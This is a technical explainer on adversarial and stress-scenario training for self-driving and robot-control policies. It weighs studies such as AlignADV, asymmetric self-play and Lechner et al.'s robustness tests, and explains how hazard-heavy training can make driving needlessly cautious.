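- **Mixture:** (1 − λ) Σ P(x) J(θ, x) + λ Σ H(x) J(θ, x), where H(x) is the probability of x in a set of stress scenarios and λ is the share of training that comes from that set.

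These objectives can favour quite different policies. Suppose three policies earn the following rewards as they pass a pedestrian, with −500 for a collision:

| Policy | She waits (99%) | She steps out (0.9%) | She runs out (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Moderate | 90 | 80 | −500 |
| Crawling | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Their scores under the four objectives are then:

| Objective | Fast | Moderate | Crawling |
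|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | **94** | 89 | 10 |
| Worst case | −500 | −500 | **10** |
| Worst 1% | −500 | **22** | 10 |
| Mixture with 10% stress scenarios | 35 | **83** | 10 |

The fast policy scores best on average, even though it hits every pedestrian who leaves the kerb. A larger collision penalty would change that, so the choice of penalty matters as much as the choice of objective. The policy that crawls past everyone scores best in the worst case, because the worst-case objective ignores how rarely anybody runs out. If the car could not avoid the runner even at a crawl, all three policies would score −500 in the worst case, and that objective could not be used to choose between them.

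The hazards in this mixture occur in the same nine-to-one proportion as on real streets. Raising their share of training from 1% to about 1.9% is enough for the moderate policy to overtake the fast one.

Engineers sometimes want to sample hazards more often only to reduce noise, without changing the policy's objective. They can do this by multiplying each sample's gradient by its importance weight, which restores the average-case objective. Without the weights, hazards count for more in the objective because they are sampled more often.

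### Random variation and trained opponents

Engineers varied simulations to make robot controllers more robust before they applied the idea to driving. In domain randomisation, they choose a range for each simulator property that they can't match exactly to reality, such as friction, a robot's mass or the lighting, and draw new values for every episode. A walking robot trained on floors with many levels of grip has a good chance of coping with a real floor if the real grip falls within the range. The training objective is still average performance, but over a wide distribution that engineers choose rather than the one expected in use.

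Random variation is easy to run and requires no knowledge of the policy's weaknesses, but it is inefficient when a failure depends on several unusual values at once. If the policy fails only when friction, visibility and a pedestrian's speed are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, independent draws produce that combination on average once in 1,000 episodes.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the random draws with an opponent. One network controls a simulated robot and another applies disturbing forces to it, for example by pushing at its foot. Whatever reward the controller earns, the adversary loses. Training alternates between them: the adversary stays fixed while the controller improves, and then the controller stays fixed while the adversary looks for better ways to disturb it. In symbols, the aim is

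max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ),

where ψ stands for the adversary's parameters. This is the worst-case objective again, except that the worst case is whatever the adversary manages to find.

The limit on how hard the adversary can push strongly affects how much the controller learns. If the adversary can topple any robot, it will do so every time and the controller will learn nothing useful. If the limit is too low, the adversary adds little to ordinary training.

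### The adversarial training loop

For driving, the opponent is usually another vehicle. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, describe a loop of this kind and then propose their own version, AlignADV. They start from CAT, one of the generators that Stoler and colleagues found too aggressive. Training with it repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a recorded traffic scene and a nearby vehicle to serve as the adversary.
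2. A network that has learned to predict traffic proposes several paths for that vehicle. AlignADV uses 32.
3. For each path, the program multiplies the probability that a driver would take it, the probability of the car's likely response, and the probability that the two would then collide. It picks the path with the highest product.
4. The policy drives through the altered scene, and the program records its observations, actions and rewards.
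5. The program updates the policy, and the next attack targets the updated version.

Researchers call this closed-loop training because the policy's progress affects later attacks. Within an episode, however, the adversary follows a fixed path whatever the car does, so the simulation is closer to a replay with one path altered. A policy could learn to rely on that, for example by driving as if the other driver never brakes.

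The loop can also run in a few large rounds. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) applied it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It trained four agents over three generations, each time on failures that rare-event search methods had found in the previous version. The agents collided less often after each generation. The test drew its scenarios uniformly from the available range, so the results don't show how often the agents would crash in actual use.

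Step 5 can cause the policy to lose its ability to handle old attacks, because it trains on them less as the attacks change. The adversary can then succeed with those attacks again. AlignADV therefore keeps the five most recent altered versions of each recorded scene and continues to train on them.

### Keeping the scenarios solvable

Rewarding an adversary for collisions gives it no incentive to leave the car a way to avoid crashing. If every action in an unsolvable scenario leads to the same penalty, training on that scenario only adds noise. Feng and colleagues used the same argument to justify skipping uncritical states in dense reinforcement learning. If the penalties differ slightly, training on the scenario can harm the controller. For example, driving too slowly may delay the crash and slightly reduce the penalty, and training will then reinforce that behavior.

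Mei and colleagues therefore add a constraint to the adversary's problem. It should choose the scenario x that minimises the current policy's reward, J(θ, x), subject to

max over all policies π of J(π, x) ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum level of safe performance. Nobody can try every possible policy, so the researchers test each scenario with a single expert that follows written rules. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will be over the next few moments. It projects its own path forwards and brakes to a stop if a collision threatens from the front or side. If a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

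This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert steers along its lane and has no rule for swerving, so it may fail a scenario that a better driver would survive. It also knows the future, so it may get through situations that no car with real sensors could handle. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van until half a second before she steps out. The expert brakes before she appears, so the scenario counts as solvable, but a car with real sensors could avoid her only by slowing down for every parked van. Mei and colleagues suggest using several more advanced experts in future, which would help with scenarios that require swerving. It would help with hidden pedestrians only if those experts had to rely on what a car can observe.

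The generator learns from the expert's verdicts through direct preference optimisation, a method that engineers also use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Here each pair consists of two paths for the same adversary in the same scene, a solvable one w and an unsolvable one l. If G is the probability that the generator gives to a path and G₀ is the probability before tuning, the loss for each pair is

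−log σ(β [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.05. Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If tuning doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.659. A value of β this small leaves a lot of room for further improvement, so the generator can move a long way from where it started.

A scene yields no pairs if all 32 paths are solvable. If all 32 are unsolvable, the program ranks a path higher the further the expert gets along its route before crashing.

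Tuning reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These percentages imply a total of about 15,360 scenarios, or 32 paths for each of the study's 480 scenes. The remaining scenarios were about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.577 seconds, compared with 0.582 before tuning. The paths were also almost as far apart from one another. But the same expert supplied the training pairs and judged the result, so the figures show that the generator learned to satisfy this expert but are weaker evidence that a real car could get through.

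Only about 4% of the original paths were unsolvable, but their share of the scenarios that the policy practised on could have been much higher. The loop trains the policy on the path most likely to cause a collision, and unsolvable paths are strong candidates for that.

### Choosing which scenarios to practise

A policy gains little from practising scenarios it already handles. AlignADV's curriculum therefore samples each stored scenario with probability proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the current policy will get through it.

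Suppose there are four scenarios:

| Predicted success, p | Weight, 1 − p | Share of training | Share with weight p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 36% | 21% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |

A scenario in which the current policy has no chance of success gets the largest share of training. That may be right if the policy can still learn to solve it, but if the scenario is unsolvable, the sampler wastes that training.

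The waste also grows as the policy improves. Suppose 4% of the stored scenarios are unsolvable and the policy succeeds in 80% of the others. With perfect predictions, unsolvable scenarios take up 17% of training, and this share rises to 68% when the policy succeeds in 98% of the others. If only 0.13% of the scenarios are unsolvable, as after AlignADV's tuning, the shares are about 0.6% and 6%. This sampler therefore depends heavily on the solvability filter, especially near the end of training.

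A common alternative, p(1 − p), shown in the last column of the table, gives the most practice where success and failure are equally likely. It gives no practice on unsolvable scenarios, because p is zero. It also gives none on a solvable scenario in which the policy always fails, at least until practice on easier ones raises p above zero. Engineers have some reason to prefer 1 − p if they trust their solvability check, but p(1 − p) is probably safer if they don't.

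Either rule needs an estimate of p for every stored scenario, but running all the scenarios after each update would take too long, so Mei and colleagues train another network to predict p. One of its inputs, which they call a behavioural fingerprint, is the 298 steering and acceleration values that the policy chooses in 149 fixed situations. The network also receives 20 situations from an earlier run of the scenario, the actions that the current policy would take in them, and several estimates of how well those actions would turn out. Some of these estimates come from the policy's own training and others from two experienced policies. The program updates its predictions every 25,000 simulation steps.

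The predictor is right about 73% of the time. It does better on the cases that matter most for sampling. Of the tenth it rates most likely to end in failure, 88.5% do. Removing the fingerprint lowers accuracy only from 72.9% to 72.8%, and precision in that top tenth from 88.5% to 87.4%, so Mei and colleagues' own tests don't support their claim that the fingerprint is essential. Removing the step-by-step value estimates lowers accuracy more, to 69.7%.

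The probability that an episode includes a newly generated attack also follows a schedule. With the study's settings, it rises steadily from zero to 90% over the first half of training and then stays there, so the policy trains on little ordinary traffic in the second half.

### What AlignADV achieved

Mei and colleagues used nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic, 382 for training and 98 for testing. They trained each policy for up to a million simulation steps and tested it both in the ordinary scenes and in adversarial ones. The crash rates below include the variation between training runs:

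| Training method | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% |
| Unconstrained attacks (CAT) | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty scores | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% |
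| Solvable attacks, past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% |
| Solvable attacks, predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% |

They also counted how many steps each method took to reach a given crash rate, below 16% in ordinary scenes and below 36% in adversarial ones:

| Training method | Steps to target, ordinary | Steps to target, adversarial |
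|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | not reached | not reached |
| Unconstrained attacks (CAT) | 950,002 | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 692,842 | 894,846 |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty scores | 876,497 | 949,956 |
| Solvable attacks, past results | 913,249 | 784,701 |
| Solvable attacks, predicted success (AlignADV) | 564,274 | 656,094 |

In ordinary scenes, the full method had 26% fewer crashes than training with unconstrained attacks and reached the target in 40.6% fewer steps. These savings don't seem to include the preparation, which involved running the expert through thousands of scenarios and recording many saved policies to train the predictor.

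In ordinary scenes, the policy trained with unconstrained attacks crashed less and completed more of its route than the one trained on replay alone. This fits poorly with Mei and colleagues' warning that unsolvable scenarios severely degrade driving in normal traffic. The warning may still hold for a generator that produces more unsolvable scenarios, or for a policy that already drives well. A policy that crashes in almost one in five ordinary scenes can still learn a lot from any additional practice.

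It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the attacks being hostile. With only 382 recorded scenes to learn from, a policy might benefit from any kind of altered scene. Training another policy on random, plausible changes to the same vehicles' paths would separate the effect of variety from that of hostility, but the tables include no such comparison.

The evidence for curricula is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. In ordinary scenes, choosing scenarios by a fixed difficulty score or by the policy's past results gave practically the same crash rate as choosing them at random, and both methods took longer to reach the crash target. The fixed scores also lowered route completion by more than three percentage points, perhaps because scenarios kept their high scores after the policy had mastered them. Anyone who tested only these two curricula would reasonably conclude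 that random sampling was good enough.

Sampling by predicted success did better, with a crash rate of 11.80% against 14.79% for random sampling. But on 98 test scenes, the difference is about three crashes, and individual training runs varied by around two. In adversarial scenes, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. AlignADV's sampler may well help, but we would need a larger test set and more runs to be confident of it. The evidence that the full method improves on replay is stronger, particularly in adversarial scenes, where the crash rate fell from 40.31% with replay to 31.37%.

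Even the best policy crashed in more than 11% of ordinary nine-second scenes. Such a policy still has common mistakes to correct, so the study provides little evidence of how the method would work on a car that crashes once in a million miles, where the curse of rarity is most severe.

### Learning from near misses

A policy that seldom crashes has more near misses than crashes to learn from. Feng, Zhu and colleagues studied training on near misses in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, which University of Michigan Engineering announced in *Self-driving cars*. Several of the researchers had previously worked on dense reinforcement learning. The team wanted to overcome what team member Henry Liu calls the seesaw problem, in which developers train a policy to correct one fault and then another side of that fault, or an entirely new fault, appears.

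When a controller fails in simulation, developers often add more crashes to its training data. Liu argues that training works better with both crashes and near misses. He says near misses are a thousand times as common in simulation, so a million simulated trips with one crash would also include about a thousand near misses.

A near miss also shows that the scenario was solvable, because the car got through, so no expert needs to check it unless the other driver did all the avoiding. A crash shows the policy an action that failed but not one that would have worked. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian in one episode and stops 20 centimetres short of her in another, after braking a quarter of a second earlier. Comparing the two episodes shows that the timing of the braking mattered. A thousand near misses may also cover several kinds of hazard, whereas one crash covers only one, so training on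 them could be less likely to repair one fault at the expense of another.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) builds on robust adversarial reinforcement learning by having the attacking vehicle adapt to the car's current ability and create near misses. The car practises evading them and continuing on its way. The approach draws on the idea, from research on human learning, that people learn well from a slightly more capable partner. The limit on the attacker's strength rises with the car's ability, so engineers don't have to fix it in advance. The framework also measures how critical each near miss was.

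University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance in the *Nature Communications* study, based on testing at Mcity. A picture caption in the same announcement gives the figure as "up to 90%". Neither the announcement nor the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's shorter notice, *Self-driving cars*, states what the researchers measured or what they compared it with.

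The missing baseline matters because only a comparison with training on crashes alone measures what the near misses added. Suppose a car crashes 10 times per million miles before retraining, 5 times after retraining on crashes alone, and once after retraining on both crashes and near misses. The combined training has cut the crash rate by 90% compared with the original car and by 80% compared with training on crashes alone. If training on crashes alone had already brought the rate down to 1.2, the reduction from the original car would still be 90%, but the near misses would account for very little of it.

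## How training on stress scenarios distorts ordinary behaviour

A car can cut its crash rate by 90% by stopping whenever somebody stands near the road. It would do very well on a score that counts only crashes, but it would be of little use. Several mechanisms can push a retrained policy towards such conservative behaviour. They require different fixes, so engineers need to work out which one is responsible.

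### Wrong base rates

Suppose a controller loses 1 point for stopping for a pedestrian and 1,000 points for hitting her, and stopping always prevents the collision. If one in 10,000 pedestrians at the kerb steps out, the controller loses an average of 1,000/10,000, or 0.1 points, each time it drives on, so it should drive on. It should stop only when the probability that the pedestrian will step out exceeds 1 in 1,000.

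Now suppose engineers make the hazard a hundred times as frequent in training, without correcting for it. If p is the real probability and k the oversampling factor, the policy learns a probability p′ that satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = k × p/(1 − p).

The odds rise from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999, so p′ is about 1%. Driving on now appears to carry an expected penalty of almost 10 points, so the policy stops every time. Over 10,000 real passes, it incurs 10,000 points in penalties, at 1 point per stop, to avoid one collision with a penalty of 1,000.

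Oversampling the hazard tenfold would have left the learned probability just below 0.1%, and the policy would still have driven on. Engineers who gradually increase the share of hazards may therefore see no harm at first and then a sudden change.

A real policy can also detect whether a pedestrian at the kerb is sitting on a bench, looking at a phone or leaning forwards, and estimate a different risk for each. Hundredfold oversampling then lowers the real risk at which the car stops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The car still passes someone sitting on a bench but stops for many people who are merely standing. Ranking situations correctly by danger but reacting at too low a risk is the sign of a wrong base rate. If the policy outputs probabilities, engineers can compare them with frequencies in ordinary scenarios, and the odds should be too high by roughly the same factor everywhere.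 More training on the same mixture won't help, because the policy has learned that mixture correctly.

### Worst cases without probabilities

A worst-case objective ignores probabilities, so it would make the policy stop even if only one pedestrian in a billion stepped out. Restoring the ordinary mix of scenarios would correct a wrong base rate, but it would not change this behaviour.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) measured both average and worst-case driving performance. The simulated car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary added errors to its steering and acceleration, each up to 20% of the maximum. Leaving the road counted as a collision.

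The study compared an ordinary policy, trained without disturbances, with four adversarially trained ones. Two were trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning and two with neural fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. For each method, one adversary's reward was exactly what the car lost (a zero-sum game), and the other's also included a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the maximum.

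The zero-sum versions failed in three ways:

- The car became too cautious and drove poorly.
- It failed so often early in training that it never recovered.
- The adversary almost always pushed as hard as it could, so the car learned to handle that one kind of push and coped badly with others.

Across the tests, most of the adversarially trained policies had a lower average reward and a higher collision rate than the ordinary policy. The exception was fictitious self-play with the bonus. When Ma and colleagues limited how fast the steering could turn, or moved the axles, this policy left the road less often than the ordinary one, and its reward was only slightly lower. Under strong disturbances, its reward was higher and it never left the road in 500 drives, which suggests a true rate below about 0.6% that may not be zero.

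Worst-case training can therefore lower average performance without improving safety. The comparison somewhat favours the successful method, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus after trying several values. The road also had no other traffic, so they could not measure the kind of needless braking that matters most in a city.

### Crashes that no action could avoid

Before tuning, the generator that Mei and colleagues used sometimes made a vehicle in the next lane drive straight into the side of the policy's car. Driving slowly can delay such a crash, which reduces the penalty because training programs usually discount later penalties slightly. With a discount of 1% per 0.1-second step, a one-second delay cuts the penalty by about 10%. Since the policy can't tell in advance which episodes will end this way, it may slow down in all of them. Extra caution learned from a wrong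 base rate at least prevents some collisions, but this slowing prevents none, so the sign of the problem is that speed falls without a drop in crashes on the training scenarios.

Mei and colleagues' results are poor evidence for this mechanism, because even unconstrained attacks reduced crashes in ordinary scenes. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested it more directly by training two policies together, a teacher and a student. The teacher controls some of the vehicles and earns a reward when the student collides, but loses reward if it collides when it controls all the vehicles. It also earns more for staying close to recorded traffic. The student learns to avoid the collisions.

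The researchers then removed parts of the teacher's objective and measured how the student drove in two tests. One used more than 100 hand-designed highway hazards, such as aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking, and the other used ordinary recorded highway scenes.

| What the teacher had to produce | Collisions, designed hazards | Collisions, ordinary highway |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic and solvable scenarios | 8.78% | 0.00% |
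| The same, but with an unfair solvability check | 1.3% | 0.29% |
| Realistic scenarios only | 2.14% | 1.75% |
| Solvable scenarios only | 18.62% | 2.33% |
| Neither | 16.37% | 2.48% |

Without the solvability requirement, the student had about a quarter as many collisions on the hazards. But in ordinary traffic it made sudden evasive manoeuvres for no reason, and collided in 1.75% of cases instead of none. Excessive caution can evidently cause crashes as well as delays, and anyone who tested only on hazards would have missed these crashes and picked the worse driver.

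The check in the second row was unfair because the teacher coordinated all the vehicles, so it could attack the student harder than it attacked itself. Many of the scenarios the teacher solved were probably unsolvable for the student. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by separating the teacher's attacking and demonstrating parts and replaying the same attack against both the student and the demonstrator.

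Removing the requirement also made the scenarios harder in general, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of impossible scenarios from those of very difficult ones. It does show that better results on hazards can come with worse ordinary driving.

### Forgetting and limited capacity

A network uses the same parameters for hazards and for quiet traffic. When training shifts towards hazards, the updates can overwrite what the network learned from ordinary driving, which is called catastrophic forgetting. When this happens, performance in ordinary driving is good earlier in training but declines as ordinary episodes become scarce. A network may also be too small to represent both kinds of behaviour. In that case, improving one makes the other worse, and a larger network should improve both.

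*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) measures over-caution by comparing policies trained with its own generator, SAGE, and with CAT, whose attacks AlignADV also used as a baseline. In ordinary recorded scenes, the CAT-trained policy drove 22% more slowly than the SAGE-trained one and completed 67% of its route, compared with 77%. Its crash rate was no lower, at 18% compared with 16%, each plus or minus 5 percentage points.

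The researchers credit SAGE with reducing catastrophic forgetting, but unavoidable crashes could equally explain the slower policy's speed at the end of training. Showing that this policy forgot would require evidence that it had once driven better. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Mei and colleagues' study, a policy trained with CAT completed about 76% of its route in ordinary scenes, so the results for CAT differ between the two studies almost as much as the results for CAT and SAGE differ in the SAGE study.

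*SEAL* (2024), which introduced the generator of that name, reports that policies trained with rival generators sometimes did slightly better on one type of failure, but only by doing worse on the other. This pattern is closer to what limited network capacity would produce, and it resembles the seesaw problem that Henry Liu describes. However, a poorly chosen mixture of attacks could produce the same pattern even in a large enough network.

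Zhang and colleagues also used their teacher to train two complete driving systems, which plan from laser scans. One represents nearby vehicles as separate boxes, and the other estimates how likely each part of the road is to be occupied. They collided in 58.3% and 52.3% of the designed hazards when trained only on ordinary highway scenes, but neither collided after training on the teacher's scenarios.

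Their ordinary driving changed by very different amounts:

| System and training | Distance covered, ordinary highway | Average acceleration | Goal reached safely, designed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full knowledge of the traffic | 483 | 0.25 | 90.6% |
| Boxes, ordinary scenes | 498 | 0.14 | 40.2% |
| Boxes, teacher's scenarios | 482 | 0.18 | 92.6% |
| Occupancy, ordinary scenes | 460 | 0.36 | 31.2% |
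| Occupancy, teacher's scenarios | 300 | 1.02 | 64.2% |

The system that used boxes slowed by 3%, matching the expert. The occupancy system covered 35% less distance and accelerated and braked almost three times as much. It never collided, but it failed to reach its goal properly in more than a third of the hazard scenarios.

The teacher's choice of hazards can't be the whole explanation, because the same teacher produced the scenarios for both systems. Its style of attack isn't the cause either, because the occupancy system covered just as little distance (297) after training directly on the designed hazards. Perhaps this system was less able to distinguish dangerous vehicles from harmless ones, and so drove cautiously around both. Zhang and colleagues say only that it relies more on difficult scenarios during training and drives more conservatively as a result.

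### Cues that exist only in the simulator

A policy may also learn to recognise simulated hazards by a detail that has nothing to do with danger. Suppose a program moves attacking vehicles along smooth paths, while the other vehicles, copied from recordings, jitter slightly because of measurement errors. The policy can avoid every attack by braking for anything that moves smoothly. Its driving then looks excellent in the simulator, in both ordinary and stress scenarios, but on a real road, where vehicles don't jitter, it may brake for all of them. If smooth motion had marked the harmless vehicles instead, the policy might not brake even for real hazards.

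Held-out scenarios from the same simulator would not reveal this fault, because they contain the same cue. Engineers can look for it by changing details that should not matter. If adding jitter to the attackers' paths makes the policy stop braking for them, it was responding to a detail of those paths rather than to the danger of a collision.

Ma and colleagues' third failure is a mild case of this, since the car learned to rely on an adversary that always pushed with maximum force. The last two rows of Zhang and colleagues' table may show another. Student controllers trained on unrealistic attacks collided about twice as often on the designed hazards as those trained on realistic, solvable ones. What the first group learned did not transfer even to another set of simulated scenarios.

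### Safety rules on a real robot

The experiments described so far took place in simulation. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. The robot is a four-wheeled carrier that follows a human operator at a distance of about one metre. Its vision network classifies camera images as a gesture to start, a gesture to stop, or neither. Once the robot is active, its follow network uses 541 distances from a laser scanner to select whether the robot stays still, drives forwards or drives backwards, with or without turning. The networks were trained on 1,825 labelled images and 2,705 labelled scans.

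The researchers added safety rules to the training. Each rule covers a protected region D, a set of possible inputs for which they prescribe the acceptable output z. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ (1/k) Σ max_{x in Dⱼ} L(zⱼ, f(x)).

Here f is the network and L is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. The first term is the average loss on the n training examples. The second is the average, over the k protected regions, of the worst loss within each region, and λ sets the weight of this term. Ordinary adversarial training of image classifiers corresponds to protecting a small region around each training image.

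The follow network was not allowed to drive forwards when an object was within 20 centimetres. At safety level 1, the rule applied when at least three neighbouring laser rays measured 20 centimetres or less and all the others measured up to 3 metres. At level 2, one short ray was enough. Level 3 extended the range of the other rays to 4 metres. To guarantee that the network complied with the rule, the program calculated an upper limit on the loss throughout each region.

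At level 3, the network therefore had a purely worst-case objective, since it had to avoid driving forwards for every combination of the other 540 distances within the range, including combinations that no real room could produce.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

- **Transient error:** the loss exceeds a threshold for one input but stays below it for all inputs close by. The robot might misread a single camera frame.
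- **Systematic error:** the loss exceeds the threshold for every input.
- **Conditional error:** the average loss exceeds the threshold within some set of inputs but not outside it. The robot might fail only in narrow spaces.

The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss inside the protected regions is no greater than the expected loss outside them. Training stops only when the worst loss in every region is at most a chosen limit, δ, so the expected loss inside is also at most δ. They assume that the overall training loss is at least δ, which rules out tasks that the network can fit almost perfectly, and that the expected loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss. The expected loss outside the regions must then be at least δ. They also assume that the regions are bounded parts of the possible data and that no training example contradicts a rule.

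This compares two sets of inputs for the same network, so it can't show that the safety rules made the network worse than an ordinary one. To reach that conclusion, Lechner and colleagues also assume that distant examples do not affect each other and that retraining creates no new errors by itself. Any additional errors should then lie near the edges of the protected regions. For the follow robot, those are situations where something is close by but driving forwards is still correct.

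They tested each follow network in seven ordinary situations:

| Safety level | Tests passed | Accuracy, training scans | Accuracy, validation scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 7 of 7 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 5 of 7 | 99.7% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 97.1% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 0 of 7 | 57.3% | 53.2% |

The level 1 network failed the tests that required driving around boxes and through a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed these tests and another that required driving through a gate. Both networks failed only when driving forwards, as expected from the edge argument. These errors are conditional, like those of a car that will not drive past a pedestrian at the kerb.

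The standard network was not safe either. The researchers constructed a scan showing a large object 10 centimetres ahead, and the network output a command to drive forwards. The networks trained with safety rules are provably immune to such attacks, but they performed worse at the task.

The training protected the vision network against small changes to each image. It allowed every colour value to change by up to ε steps on a scale of 256, where people can't see a change of two steps. Over seven tests, misread gestures wrongly switched the robot on or off twice with standard training, twice with ε = 1, and 18 times with ε = 2. The 18 errors were spread across all seven tests, and Lechner and colleagues interpret them as transient.

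The study covers one robot and seven tests per network. The level 1 network failed twice and the standard network never failed, but if the two were equally good, both failures would fall to level 1 about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the collapse at level 3. The evidence also applies more directly to worst-case rules than to retraining with simulated scenarios. A protected region restricts the response to one observation at a time and can include physically impossible inputs, whereas a good simulator produces plausible sequences in which the policy has time to slow down, observe again and drive on.

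### Larger networks and newer methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) checked whether newer methods had solved the problem. They tested 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger limits on parameter size, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training.

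In the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Each model drove 200 times in summer and winter, the seasons in its training data, and 200 times in autumn and at night, which were not in that data. Most models with standard training completed all 200 drives in the familiar seasons. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny, deliberately harmful changes, impaired larger networks and vision transformers less, but none could drive safely after training against the strongest attacks. It also made driving in the unfamiliar conditions worse, especially in autumn.

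The second task was the gesture recognition from the earlier robot, with 459 new test images. Some results were:

| Network and training | New images, no attack | Validation images, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer, strong attacks (ε = 8) | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large transformer, strong attacks and weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

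Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm from adversarial training still exceeds the gains from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. That is a fair summary of the results for most of their models, but not for the large transformer in the last row. Adversarial training made it far more resistant to attack, and it was no less accurate than its standard version. It was still about five percentage points less accurate than the small transformer with standard training.

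In the third task, increasing the laser-guided follow network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised validation accuracy at safety level 2 only from 76.3% to 78.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. No network trained with a safety rule reached 80%, the accuracy that the earlier robot had needed to perform acceptably.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Lechner and colleagues trace the debate to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2018 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, which gives an example in which the two unavoidably conflict. Each input in the example has one feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time and that an attacker can't reverse. It also has many weak features, each only slightly better than a guess. Together, the weak features are almost always right, but an attacker who can change each of them a little can reverse them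 all.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on unaltered inputs, a classifier has to use the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to attack. In this example, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task itself.

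Raghunathan and colleagues replied in 2019, in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, that the loss of accuracy can also come from too little data. They constructed a problem in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust. Adversarial training on a limited sample still produced a less accurate predictor than standard training, but the gap closed with more data. In experiments with images, adding unlabelled examples recovered most of the lost accuracy.

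Network size may matter as well. A network can fit n examples, each made up of d numbers, with about n parameters. Lechner and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and Sellke that the network needs at least about n × d parameters to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The gesture data comprise roughly 1,800 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, so n × d is about 360 million. The large transformer, with 304 million parameters, comes closest. For the laser data, n × d is only about 1.5 million, and networks well above that size still performed poorly, so having enough parameters may be necessary but is not sufficient.

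More than one of these causes seems to have affected the 2021 robot results. At safety level 1, the follow network fitted its training scans slightly better than the standard network did but lost eight percentage points on validation scans. A network that was too small would have struggled with the training scans too, so a shortage of data is the more likely explanation. At level 3, the follow network could not fit even the training scans. A much larger network did no better in 2022, so the rule itself, or the way the program enforced it, was probably too demanding.

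Whether a driving policy can learn caution around pedestrians without slowing unnecessarily in ordinary traffic depends on what the car can observe. If a pedestrian who is about to step out looks exactly like one who will stay, the policy must treat them alike, and any extra caution will slow the car in ordinary traffic however much data it trains on. If pedestrians usually turn their heads before stepping out, a policy could learn to brake for those who do and drive past the others. To learn how often a turned head is followed by a step into the road, it also needs examples of the many pedestrians who turn their heads and then stay on the kerb.

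## Keeping ordinary behaviour intact, and checking that it is

Keeping ordinary scenarios in the training set is the simplest way to show a policy the pedestrians who turn their heads and then stay on the kerb. It also counters forgetting. If every batch includes some ordinary driving, an update that makes the policy worse at it raises the loss at once, and later updates can repair the damage. The drawback is that ordinary episodes use computing time that could have gone to practising hazards.

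Mixing corrects a wrong base rate only if hazards become almost as rare in training as they are in use. In the earlier example, one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out, and the car should stop only if the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. Hazards can then make up at most about one in 1,000 training episodes, so practising 1,000 hazards would take a million episodes.

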